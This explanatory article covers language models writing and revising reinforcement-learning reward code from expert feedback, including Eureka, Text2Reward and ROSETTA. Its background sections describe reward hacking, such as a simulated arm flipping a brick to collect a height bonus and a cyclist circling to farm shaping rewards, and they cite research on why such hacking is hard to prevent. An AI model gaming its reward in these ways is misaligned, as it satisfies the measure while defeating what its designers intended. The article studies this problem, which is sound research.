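# Reward functions written by language models from expert feedback, and how well they train agents

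## Reward functions and why people want help writing them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a simulated robot, a game player or a machine's controller learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the rule that computes it is called a reward function. This function determines what the agent will learn, and good ones are hard to write. Since 2023 researchers have used language models to write reward functions as short programs, or reward code. Some systems, such as Eureka, also revise the code based on how the trained agents behave. In others, human experts guide the revisions with comments, rankings or recordings. People can read the code, so in principle they can check an agent's goal before training starts.

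### One robot task

Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The agent receives the state twenty times a second. The state consists of the angles and speeds of the arm's six joints and three fingers, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the bricks' distances from the point where the fingertips would meet. The agent responds with an action, which is nine numbers that set the speeds of the joints and fingers. One attempt, or episode, lasts 150 steps, or seven and a half seconds. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and here it is a neural network. Policy training adjusts the network so that its actions lead to more reward.

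Training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over the episode with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is an average over the episodes the policy produces. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of a 150-step episode adds only about 0.22 to the return, so the agent gets a higher return by finishing early.

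The simplest reward for this task is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. Researchers call such a reward sparse. It states the goal exactly, but an untrained arm that moves at random will almost never stack a brick, so nearly every episode returns zero and the learner has nothing to go on. Popov and colleagues got no progress on the full task this way. A dense reward gives credit along the way. The version that worked for them looks like this in outline:

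```python
def reward(state):
    if bricks_stacked(state):
        return 1.0
    if brick_height(state) > 0.03:   # metres: the arm must be holding it
        return 0.25 + 0.25 * closeness(brick, stacking_site)
    if fingers_around_brick(state):
        return 0.125
    return 0.125 * closeness(fingers, brick)
```

The function `closeness` rises from 0 to 1 as two things approach each other. Each named term is a reward component. With only the grasping bonus added to the sparse reward, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a component for reaching made this faster, but the arm learned nothing beyond grasping. It learned to stack only when the reward also rose as the held brick neared the other one. The sparse reward alone was also enough when Popov and colleagues started episodes at points along a trained controller's successful runs, but that method requires a controller or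 a person who can already do the task.

The dense reward also needed several repairs. In one version the arm never stacked its brick, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In another it flipped the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the bonus depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned upside down. A reply in the paper's comments adds that the bonus was a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm, so a flip earned all of it.

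This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Careful wording can close a particular loophole, but it can't always prevent reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) compare a proxy reward, which the agent trains on, with the true reward the designer has in mind. They call the proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that this holds across all policies, including those that act partly at random, only if one of the two rewards is constant. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the policies are restricted to a finite set.

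### Shaping, and the one form of it with a guarantee

Adding intermediate rewards to a task reward is called shaping, and it can reward the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016) gives a small example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides. A cyclist must move along a row of positions to reach a goal worth 100, and each move costs 1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back costs 1, so the cyclist gains 1 on every round trip and earns the most by going back and forth forever without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded driving towards the goal without punishing driving away, and the agent rode in circles around the start with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

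Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a rough measure of how promising that state is, and rewards only the change in potential from s to the next state s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential rises by 3 with each position in the cyclist's row and there is no discounting. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4. The round trip therefore loses 2, the same as it did without a bonus.

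The same cancellation happens over any sequence of states. When one adds up the discounted shaping rewards, each potential on arrival cancels the potential on the next departure, and only the two ends remain:

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting term is the same for every policy. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the final term vanishes in an endless discounted task if Φ is bounded, and that in a task with episodes the designer can remove it by setting Φ to zero wherever an episode ends. Shaping then shifts every policy's return by the same constant, so the best policy stays the best, even if Φ is a poor guide to progress. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this guarantee extends to potentials that change during training, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language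 Model Guidance* (2026) relies on their result to keep improving the potential while the agent learns. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added transition reward preserves the best policy in every environment.

The guarantee concerns only the optimal policy, and a learner with a limited training budget may end up far from it. It also assumes that the task reward is already correct. Bahrpeyma classes generated reward programs as reward replacement, because they usually take the place of the task reward. The guarantee therefore does not cover a reward that a language model writes from scratch, unless someone proves a link between that reward and the task reward.

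### The reward design problem

Because the reward may be wrong, experimenters grade the trained agent by a separate measure, the benchmark score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for automated reward writing, gives the example of a robot that should lift a cube and hold it for two seconds. The reward might add up components for reaching, lifting and holding, while the benchmark score is the share of attempts that end in a full two-second hold, so eight successes in ten attempts give 0.8. Test environments usually also come with a hand-written reward, called the reference reward, which experimenters hide from the language model.

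With these pieces the reward design problem fits in one line:

R* ∈ argmax over R of E[ F(A(R)) ]

A is the learner, meaning the whole procedure for training a policy in a given environment. A(R) is the policy it produces from reward R, and F is that policy's benchmark score. (The literature on shaping uses F for its added reward, which is unrelated.) E denotes an average over training runs, since chance can make two runs on the same reward end differently.

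The best R is not always F itself, as Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. Their agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, their word for the score, rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst as well as hunger. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. Performance peaked when thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04, and some reward functions kept the agent well watered at the expense of its fitness.

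The right R thus depends on the learner as well as the goal. For example, Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks, has two sets of dense rewards, one older and one newer. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained the same algorithms on both. On a group of ten tasks, a method called PaCo succeeded 26.2% of the time with the older rewards and 73.6% with the newer ones. The older rewards differ widely in scale (the one for picking up and placing an object reaches about 1,200 on success), while the newer ones all stay between 0 and 10. McLean and colleagues think the common scale makes it easier for the learner to estimate future reward.

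Reward functions differ in optimisability, which is how reliably training a policy on a reward reaches the goal that the reward encodes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a trade-off between optimisability and fidelity to the designer's intent, with sparse success signals at one end and bonuses that make training easier but distort the goal at the other. Designers usually look for a compromise by trial and error. They write a reward, train a policy, watch what it does and try again, a process that researchers jokingly call "graduate student descent". Each try requires a full round of policy training and the attention of someone who knows both the task and the code. Automated reward writing is meant to save that person's time.

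### Learning the reward from preferences

There is an older way to avoid writing a reward by hand, which is to fit a neural network to people's judgments and use its output as the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. Such a judgment is a preference. Let G₁ and G₂ be the rewards that the network assigns to the two clips, summed over their steps. The Bradley–Terry model turns these sums into a predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip:

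P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(G₁) / [exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)]

If the sums are equal, the prediction is 50%. If the first is larger by 1, it is about 73%, and if it is larger by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the choices people made. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the network's current output, and its new behaviour supplies new clips for people to compare. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Their contractors needed between half an hour and five hours per task. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function. The formula is still used, for instance in *PrefMoE* (2026).

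A neural reward model of this kind spares people the programming, but they can't read the reasons for its scores from the network's weights. A programmer can't correct a faulty line in it, as they could with the height check in the brick reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) examined learned rewards with saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. The rewards often relied on accidental features of the environment, and the saliency methods often picked out irrelevant changes. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) still listed interpretability as an open challenge and described most reward models as black boxes, though it mentions some that score separate, named qualities.

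Reward functions learned from preferences are hard to read when they are neural networks, but more readable models can also be fitted to preferences. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) used decision trees, which are hierarchies of simple rules that a person can read, and got good results even in complex control tasks. Reward code is also readable, and it is more flexible because a program can compute almost anything from the simulator's state.

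### The simulators

Nearly all the evidence on generated rewards comes from simulation, where a failed attempt breaks nothing and the program can read off exact positions and forces. These environments recur:

- MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and its standard tasks have simple jointed bodies learn to run, hop or balance.
- Isaac Gym, made by Nvidia, runs thousands of copies of a robot environment at once on a graphics processor, which makes it practical to train policies on many candidate rewards.
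- Meta-World has 50 tasks for a single robot arm, such as closing a drawer or assembling parts, and scores agents by their success rate.
- ManiSkill is a collection of tasks in which simulated robots handle objects.
- MiniGrid consists of small two-dimensional grid worlds with walls, keys and doors.
- HumanoidBench, which Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, introduced, gives a humanoid robot with dexterous hands 12 locomotion tasks and 15 manipulation tasks that involve the whole body.
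- Assistax simulates physical care: Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, built five tasks, among them feeding and scratching an itch, in which a robot arm helps a simulated person who may have tremors, weak joints and preferences about force and speed.

In all of them, reward code that a language model writes from an expert's feedback can fail in two separate ways. It may not express what the expert meant, or training a policy on it may not produce a competent agent. The sparse brick reward matched its designers' intent but still left the arm unable to stack, while the faulty grasping bonus was easy to earn and led to a flipped brick.

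## How a language model writes and revises reward code

To help produce a reward, a language model can score the agent's behaviour itself, fill in the blanks of a reward function that engineers have prepared, or write the whole function. The choice determines how much of the reward a person can read before training starts.

### Scoring behaviour directly

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-3 as the reward function. Before training, a user describes the objective with a phrase or a few examples. After an episode, a program assembles a prompt from a description of the task, the user's objective, an account of the episode, and a question asking whether the agent's behaviour met the objective. A parser turns the answer into 1 or 0, and the agent trains on that number.

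One test of GPT-3 used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing. The agent had to accept or reject on behalf of a user who, for example, would turn down anything below 30% of the money. The prompt never stated this threshold. With ten labelled examples, GPT-3 judged about as accurately as a small classifier trained on the same ten. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, while the classifier, which could not take text as input, got much worse. In a longer negotiation over books, hats and balls, agents trained on GPT-3's answers negotiated in the requested style, such as stubborn or competitive, 80% of the time, compared with 33% for agents trained on the classifier's answers and 84% for agents trained on the exact rule that defined the style.

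Direct scoring suits qualities that are hard to put into a formula. However, Kwon and colleagues' rewards are only yes or no, and a person can inspect only the prompt and a record of answers. Training also needs a judgment from the model for each new outcome, which takes a lot of computation over many episodes.

### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave GPT-4 a reward whose terms they had already written. It has this form:

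R(s, a) = − Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ( rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ) )

Here s is the state and a is the action. Each rᵢ measures the gap between the robot's state and a target ψᵢ, nᵢ turns the gap into a non-negative number (in the experiments, its square), and wᵢ is a weight. For a four-legged robot, one term compares the height of the torso with a target height. The torso is about 0.3 metres off the ground when the robot stands on four feet and 0.65 metres when it stands on two. If the target is 0.65 and the robot is on all fours, the gap is 0.35, so with a weight of 1 this term lowers the reward by 0.35², or about 0.12. GPT-4 chooses the targets and can switch a term off by setting its weight to zero, but it can't invent a new kind of term.

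The system calls GPT-4 twice. In the first call, GPT-4 fills in a form about the motion, with blanks for details such as the torso's pitch or the height of a lifted foot. In the second, it turns the completed form into code that uses a short list of functions to set the targets. When Yu and colleagues left out the form, GPT-4 often rewarded an open drawer but omitted the reward for moving the hand to the handle.

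Instead of training a policy on these rewards, a planner used them to work out a new short sequence of actions at every step, so users could watch the motion immediately and correct it. After four successive instructions, the simulated robot stood up and moonwalked. The system solved 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which GPT-4 called ready-made skills. But engineers have to prepare a new form for each type of robot, and the fixed terms limit what a reward can express.

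### Writing the whole function: the prompt

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) removed the template and had GPT-4 write the reward function from scratch. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) still begins its account of reward code with Eureka and treats newer systems as extensions of it.

Eureka's prompt contains:

- A description of the task. For a simulated humanoid it is one sentence, which asks for the robot to run as fast as possible.
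- The part of the environment's source code that computes the agent's observations, which shows GPT-4 what variables exist. A script cuts this part out, which keeps the prompt short and hides the rest of the simulator, including the reference reward.
- A function signature, meaning a sample first line that shows what the inputs and outputs should look like.
- Coding rules. The function must return the total reward together with the value of each reward component. It may take only variables that the environment defines. If it transforms a component, for example with an exponential, the scaling constant needs its own name. The code must also compile as TorchScript, a restricted form of Python for fast numerical work.

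The prompt contains no sample rewards or task-specific hints. Only the task description and environment code change between tasks, such as flying a quadcopter or opening a bottle with a pair of hands.

### What comes back: a pushing reward

One of the tasks, PushBlock, has two robot hands and two blocks, and the hands must push the blocks to their goals. This is a shortened version of a reward that Eureka produced for it:

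```python
def reward(block, left_hand, right_hand, left_goal, right_goal):
    parts = {
        "left_goal":  exp(-0.5 * distance(block, left_goal)),
        "right_goal": exp(-0.5 * distance(block, right_goal)),
        "left_hand":  exp(-0.1 * distance(block, left_hand)),
        "right_hand": exp(-0.1 * distance(block, right_hand)),
    }
    total = 0.25 * sum(parts.values())
    return total, parts
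```

The first line lists the inputs, five positions in space. The `left_goal` line measures how far the block is from the left goal and converts the distance into a number that is 1 at the goal and shrinks towards 0 further away. The constant 0.5 sets how quickly it shrinks. The `right_goal` line does the same for the right goal. The two hand lines reward each hand for being near the block, with a smaller constant, so the reward falls more slowly with distance. `total` is the average of the four components. The last line returns the total, which the agent trains on, and the separate components, which Eureka records for its report to the model.

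Suppose the goals are 0.6 metres apart. At the start the block is 0.5 metres from each goal and each hand is 0.4 metres from the block. Later the block sits on the left goal with both hands 0.1 metres away.

| Component | At the start | Block on the left goal |
|---|---|---|
| `left_goal` | exp(−0.25) = 0.779 | exp(0) = 1.000 |
| `right_goal` | exp(−0.25) = 0.779 | exp(−0.30) = 0.741 |
| `left_hand` | exp(−0.04) = 0.961 | exp(−0.01) = 0.990 |
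| `right_hand` | exp(−0.04) = 0.961 | exp(−0.01) = 0.990 |
| Total | 0.870 | 0.930 |

The push raises the reward by only 0.06, because the small constants make the exponentials nearly flat over these distances. If the two goal lines used 10 instead of 0.5, the same push would raise it by 0.26. Both versions reward moving the block towards the goals, but the steeper one gives the learner a clearer signal at close range. The steeper version would also be almost flat far from the goals, where its exponential is close to zero.

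The code also has a gap that is visible without training an agent. The benchmark gives full marks only when both sides have reached their goals, but this function takes the position of a single block and rewards it for being near either goal, so the other block has no effect on the reward. Ma and colleagues present the function as an example of clean code that people can inspect and edit. They contrast it with the reference reward, which is cluttered with abandoned lines but tracks a separate position for each side.

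### Running the code and choosing a winner

Generated code does not always run. Eureka handles this by having GPT-4 write 16 functions independently from the same prompt. If each one had an 80% chance of failing, all 16 would fail only about 3% of the time. In every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 worked. Text2Reward, another system from 2023, sends the error message back to the model for another attempt.

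Code from a language model can also do things its users did not intend, such as looping forever or overwriting files. The coding rules offer little protection because the model may not follow them. Ma and colleagues do not describe a sandbox. Running each function in an isolated process with limits on time, memory and file access would be safer.

Eureka runs one round of policy training for each function that works, using Isaac Gym and PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It keeps the function whose policy scores highest on the benchmark. The next prompt includes this function and a report on how its training went, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions of the function. These may change a constant, use a different formula for a component or add a new component. To save space, the prompt includes only the latest winning function and its report, but the program stores the best function found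 so far.

One search lasts five rounds and tries up to 80 reward functions. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of up to 400 training runs, because a single search can get stuck on a mediocre design. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

*A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes search, in which a system runs several candidate programs and compares them, from feedback, in which it uses the results of a run to revise a program. Eureka does both. To test whether revision improves on sampling alone, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 reward functions at once, the same number it writes in two rounds of 16. The best of these did worse than the best function after two rounds.

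### Reward reflection

During training, Eureka records the benchmark score and the average value of each reward component at about ten checkpoints. It then pastes these numbers into the prompt with advice on how to interpret them. Ma and colleagues call this report reward reflection. If the success rate stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole function. If a component hardly changes, the learner can't improve it in its present form, so the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the others, the model should scale it down to a similar range.

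Unlike the benchmark score alone, the component values in the report can show which part of a reward needs work. They also reflect how well the particular learning algorithm handles each component. When Ma and colleagues removed these values and left only the score, the average result on nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots.

A log from the humanoid task shows a typical revision. The reward had two components, the exponential of forward speed and the exponential of torso height. During training, the speed component rose from 1 to about 200 while the height component stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 wrote that the height component had little effect, and it divided the speed by 5 and the height by 10 before taking the exponentials. At a speed of 5.3, this reduces the speed component from about 200 to 2.9. At a height of 1.2, it reduces the height component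 from 3.3 to 1.1, which puts the two on a similar scale. GPT-4 also added a penalty for energy use. The benchmark score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

The explanations that GPT-4 gives with its code can be wrong. In another log, a robot hand had to turn an object to one target orientation after another, and the score counted consecutive successes. The first reward had a single component, for matching the target, and reached a score of 9.29. GPT-4 then added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities, and the score rose to 10.43. The penalty is zero up to a speed of 5 and exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) above that, so it is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster. It takes 0.37 off the reward at a speed of 5.1 and almost nothing at 6, which is close to the opposite of what GPT-4 described. The gain may be partly luck, since Eureka trains only one policy on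 each candidate during the search.

### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on nine standard Isaac Gym tasks and on 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, such as opening scissors or throwing an object from one hand to the other. They reported in 2023 that Eureka's rewards outperformed the human-written ones on 83% of the tasks, but their detailed results show that the 83% includes ties. Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, or 24 of 29 in total.

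They also report an average improvement of 52%, using this measure for the Isaac Gym tasks:

normalised score = (generated − sparse) / |human − sparse|

Each word stands for the benchmark score of agents trained on that kind of reward, where "sparse" means training on the benchmark score itself. A value of 1 means the generated reward did as well as the human one. A few values were extreme, such as 11.98 for one cabinet-opening reward, so Ma and colleagues limited each task's value to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

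The learning algorithm's settings were tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it chose each of its rewards from up to 400 candidates using the same measure later used to grade it, while the human reward was a single fixed function. Ma and colleagues retrained on each final reward five times, so one lucky run can't account for the results. GPT-4 is also unlikely to have memorised the human rewards, because both sets of tasks came out around or after the September 2021 cut-off of its training data.

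Eureka tested a version of Language to Rewards on the same tasks, building its terms from pieces of the human-written rewards where possible. This version performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, but much worse on the robot hand tasks. It was behind even after Eureka's first round, when each method had sampled 16 rewards. On a task with a kettle and a bucket, one of its template rewards was based only on how close various pairs of objects and hands were, and the agent trained with it succeeded 7% of the time.

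Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written rewards, and they differed more on harder tasks. A few, including the cabinet reward, correlated negatively but still scored much higher than the human-written ones. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was just rewording familiar rewards.

Ma and colleagues also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen, which nobody had managed before. They used Eureka to find a reward for turning the pen to random orientations and trained a policy with that reward. They then kept training the policy, with the same reward, on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. It learned to spin the pen many times in a row. A policy trained on the spin from scratch could not complete a single turn, so the result depended on the order of training as well as the reward.

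### Starting from human code or human comments

A person can take part in this cycle by supplying the first reward. Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4's first answer with a human-written reward and ran the rest of the search as usual. On every task they selected for this test, the result beat both the human reward and Eureka without help. On the kettle task, agents trained with the human reward succeeded 11% of the time. That reward penalized the distance between the agent's fingers and the handles and, once both hands were near the handles, added a bonus for bringing the spout to the bucket. The report showed that the bonus stayed close to zero. GPT-4 kept the same variables but capped the two distance penalties and multiplied the bonus by five, and success rose to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which variables matter but less good at combining them into a reward.

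People can also write the report, which is useful for goals that have no benchmark score, such as a running style that looks natural. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote one function per round, and a person watched the humanoid and commented in everyday language. The humanoid first moved by squat jumps, so the person asked for running. It then alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, like a duck. When the person asked for upright running, it hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then added penalties against hopping, but dropped the previous round's penalty for a low torso without mentioning it. The person noticed and asked GPT-4 to restore it.

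Twenty students then watched videos of this humanoid and of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward, in random order. A large majority preferred the one trained with comments, although it ran a little slower. Eureka had selected the automatic reward only for forward speed, so the result shows that comments can add something the speed score left out. But the result comes from one conversation about one robot.

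### What the method requires

Automatic Eureka can't work without a benchmark score, because it uses the score to choose the winning reward function in every round. The score can also matter more than the task description. Ma and colleagues took their descriptions from the benchmarks where possible, and some are confusing. The description of DoorCloseInward, for example, is to open a closed door, but the task's score seems to reward closing it. A reward function written to match this description would probably score badly, and only the score could guide GPT-4 towards the intended behaviour.

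Reward code also needs variables that capture everything that matters, and the model has to know what they mean. In the conversation about running, the function received the humanoid's state as a row of 108 numbers, which GPT-4 had to identify by position. Its penalty for having both feet off the ground uses entries 54 and 55, but according to the environment's code, those entries hold the forces at two joints, and the force-sensor readings begin at entry 75. The students still preferred the final policy, probably because of the reward's other components. (The section on how generated rewards fail during training covers such errors.) In a separate test on MuJoCo's humanoid, a long comment in the code explained what the entries contained, and Eureka's reward produced a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official reward.

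Some environments offer no suitable variables for reward code. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compared rewards from language models on web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and the robot tasks of Meta-World. How well reward code worked depended heavily on whether the program could read the relevant features of the state. The only method that worked in all four settings was to have a language model judge which of two observations showed more progress and then fit a neural reward model to these preferences. Scores given directly by the language model did nearly as well on the web tasks but much worse in NetHack. The preference method needs no named variables, but it doesn't produce readable code.

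Reward code is easier to use in a simulator than in an ordinary room. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that real-world measurements are often noisy, incomplete or missing, and they consider reward code most practical in simulation or in places fitted with sensors. When Yu and colleagues moved their system to a real robot arm, they had to reconstruct the missing variables. They used a detection model to find objects in camera images, depth measurements to fit a box around each object, and a printed marker to locate the table.

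## Turning expert comments into changes in the code

A preference between two behaviours has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) trained an agent to turn a Rubik's cube until its front face showed a pattern a person had chosen. The face has nine squares in six possible colours, which allows about ten million patterns (6⁹). Identifying one takes at least 24 yes-or-no answers, even with ideal questions. A sentence asking for orange diagonals rules out far more patterns than one such answer can.

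A comment can also give the reason for a judgment. If a person prefers a clip in which a robot moved slowly and did not hit anything, the preference alone doesn't show which difference mattered, but a remark about collisions does. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang and colleagues (2026) attached short reasons like this to preferences. Their reward model was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines when conditions changed, and policies trained on it did up to twice as well on new tasks. Wording can reveal a reason even when the speaker doesn't set out to give one. In an example from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. The choice alone might suggest that the customer likes expensive flights, but the wording suggests that the airline mattered and doesn't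 show what the customer thinks about price.

Comments are harder to use than preferences because people leave things out. They say "it" and "there", and they assume the listener remembers what they said before. In an experiment by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, one participant told an agent to follow the grey path to the star, although the agent could see neither. Another told it to go back to its first attempt, which was missing from the language model's prompt. Someone who says a spot beside the lamp is good could be praising a past move or requesting a future one. People also change their minds. If someone watches a robot stack three cubes and then asks for a row, the old reward and the old test of success are both wrong for the new request.

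### Text2Reward

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, built an early system that revises reward code from comments. Instead of an excerpt of the simulator's source code, as in Eureka, the language model receives a compact description written as Python classes, along these lines:

```python
class Robot:
    gripper_position: Array[3]
    def is_grasping(self, obj) -> bool: ...

class RigidObject:
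    position: Array[3]
    velocity: Array[3]
```

The prompt also lists useful mathematical functions. One version includes the most similar task from a library, with a working reward for it. Sending error messages back to GPT-4 lowered the share of code with errors from 10% to almost zero.

Xie and colleagues first tested the system without comments, on 17 tasks for simulated robots that handle objects. On 13 of them, the generated rewards did about as well as the expert-written ones or better in success rate and learning speed, although the learning algorithm's settings were tuned for the expert rewards. Giving GPT-4 an example usually helped, because it then tended to separate the stages of a task with conditions, so that lifting earned a reward only after grasping, instead of just adding the rewards for the stages together, as it often did without one. In a door-opening task, GPT-4 left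 out the expert's last stage, holding the door steady, and this made the behaviour easier to learn.

In the tests with comments, a user saw videos of the trained policy and its learning curve, but not the code. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the prompt for the first draft of the reward included an example. Drafts written without an example improved less. In another test, a four-legged robot had to lie down but did so the wrong way up, which the instruction had not specified. After a comment about the robot's torso, GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and the retrained robot lay down as the user wanted.

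Xie and colleagues wrote these comments themselves, for only two tasks. They knew what kind of comment would help, and the basic goal of each task did not change.

### ROSETTA: one remark, one new reward

*ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected comments from people who had not helped build the system. Each comment could correct the robot, add to its task or replace the task altogether, and the system had to respond before the person spoke again. In terms of the reward design problem, the score F changes with every comment and no program can compute it, so the only way to evaluate a policy is to show it to the person.

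ROSETTA turns a comment into code in three steps.

**Grounding** makes the comment explicit. In one case, a robot was pushing a ball towards a target, and the person had already asked for it to start further back. The next comment was "no, get it to the center." "It" is the ball, "the center" is the middle of the target, and "get" means push. By saying "no", the person rejects the robot's performance but not its goal, and the earlier request still applies. To interpret the comment, GPT-4o needs a description of what happened in the video. For short tasks, the system gives GPT-4o every fifth frame along with the objects' exact positions, and GPT-4o describes each frame and then the movement between frames. It uses these descriptions to rewrite the comment as a plain instruction and update the one-sentence description of the task.

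In **staging**, GPT-4o reads the environment's code and turns the instruction into a natural-language plan. Each stage of the plan has a single outcome, such as the ball reaching a corner of the bin. The prompt tells GPT-4o to follow the comment as given, without guessing what else the expert might want, and to point out any part that is impossible.

In the **coding** stage, another model, o1-mini, turns the plan into a program using a checklist of advice on reward design. For example, the reward for carrying a bottle to a box should switch on once the robot has grasped the bottle, because a reward that switches on only when the bottle is in the box gives the robot no guidance on the way there. The checklist also covers geometry, such as allowing for the thickness of a bin's walls. ROSETTA then repeats parts of this advice as separate review questions, and o1-mini may revise the code after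 each one. Different advice suits different comments, so ROSETTA keeps several versions of the code, trains policies on up to three of them, and lets the person choose the best result from videos.

For longer tasks, the robot chooses among ready-made skills for picking up, placing and pushing. The model then writes only the target positions, the rewards for approaching them and the tests for success, and a fixed template supplies the rest.

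One sequence of comments shows how a goal can drift. Srivastava and colleagues asked people to rate their change in satisfaction after each new video, with 50 as neutral and 100 as the best. One person first asked for a ball to be pushed as far right as possible, and rated the result 87.5. The person next asked for the best spinning motion the robot could manage, and rated it 75. The ball had rolled in a wide circle, so the person suggested using the gripper to "just rotate the ball". The grounding step turned this into an instruction to rotate the ball *towards the goal*, which the person had not mentioned, and the rating fell to 50. The person then said to forget the goal and spin the ball in place, perhaps by twisting the gripper on top of it. The robot did this, and the person rated the result 100.

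### Three measures of success

People hired by Srivastava and colleagues through the freelancing site Upwork gave 116 comments in 35 sequences. Twenty sequences had four comments each and involved pushing a ball to a target or moving a sphere between bins. The other 15 had two or three comments each and involved stacking cubes or putting objects into bins or a drawer. All the tasks used a simulated arm in ManiSkill.

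To tell misread comments from failed training, they measured three things separately:

- **Satisfaction.** The person who made the comment said whether the new behaviour was more satisfying than the old, and gave the rating described above.
- **Semantic match.** Roboticists read the grounded comment, the plan and the code, and scored each on a seven-point scale. Multiplying the three scores gives a combined score, so a mistake at any step lowers it.
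- **Optimisability.** This is the success rate of the trained policy, with success as the generated code defines it.

The average success rate was 87%. The person was more satisfied after 86% of the comments, and the average rating was 79. The combined score for semantic match was 78%, but this excludes comments that the roboticists found hard to interpret.

In the sequences of four comments, the success rate fell from 95% after the first comment to 78% after the fourth. The share of comments that left people more satisfied was 90% at the first step, 80% at the next two and about 90% at the last. Some of the decline in success came from people repeating difficult requests, and some from mistakes carried over from earlier code. ROSETTA shows the model its previous reward function, and in one case that function set the target 0.1 metres above an apple instead of at the apple. The robot had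 learned to pick up the apple anyway, partly by luck. The model copied the error into the next reward function, and the gripper never went low enough. Both the success rate and the satisfaction rating were zero.

People could word their requests freely, but Srivastava and colleagues limited the content. They asked people to accept some jitter, to avoid asking for several things at once and, in the short tasks, to avoid asking the robot to let go of an object, which is hard to learn. They also ruled out requests that depend on what happened earlier in an attempt. People broke some of these rules, but the 86% still comes mostly from requests that the system had some chance of meeting.

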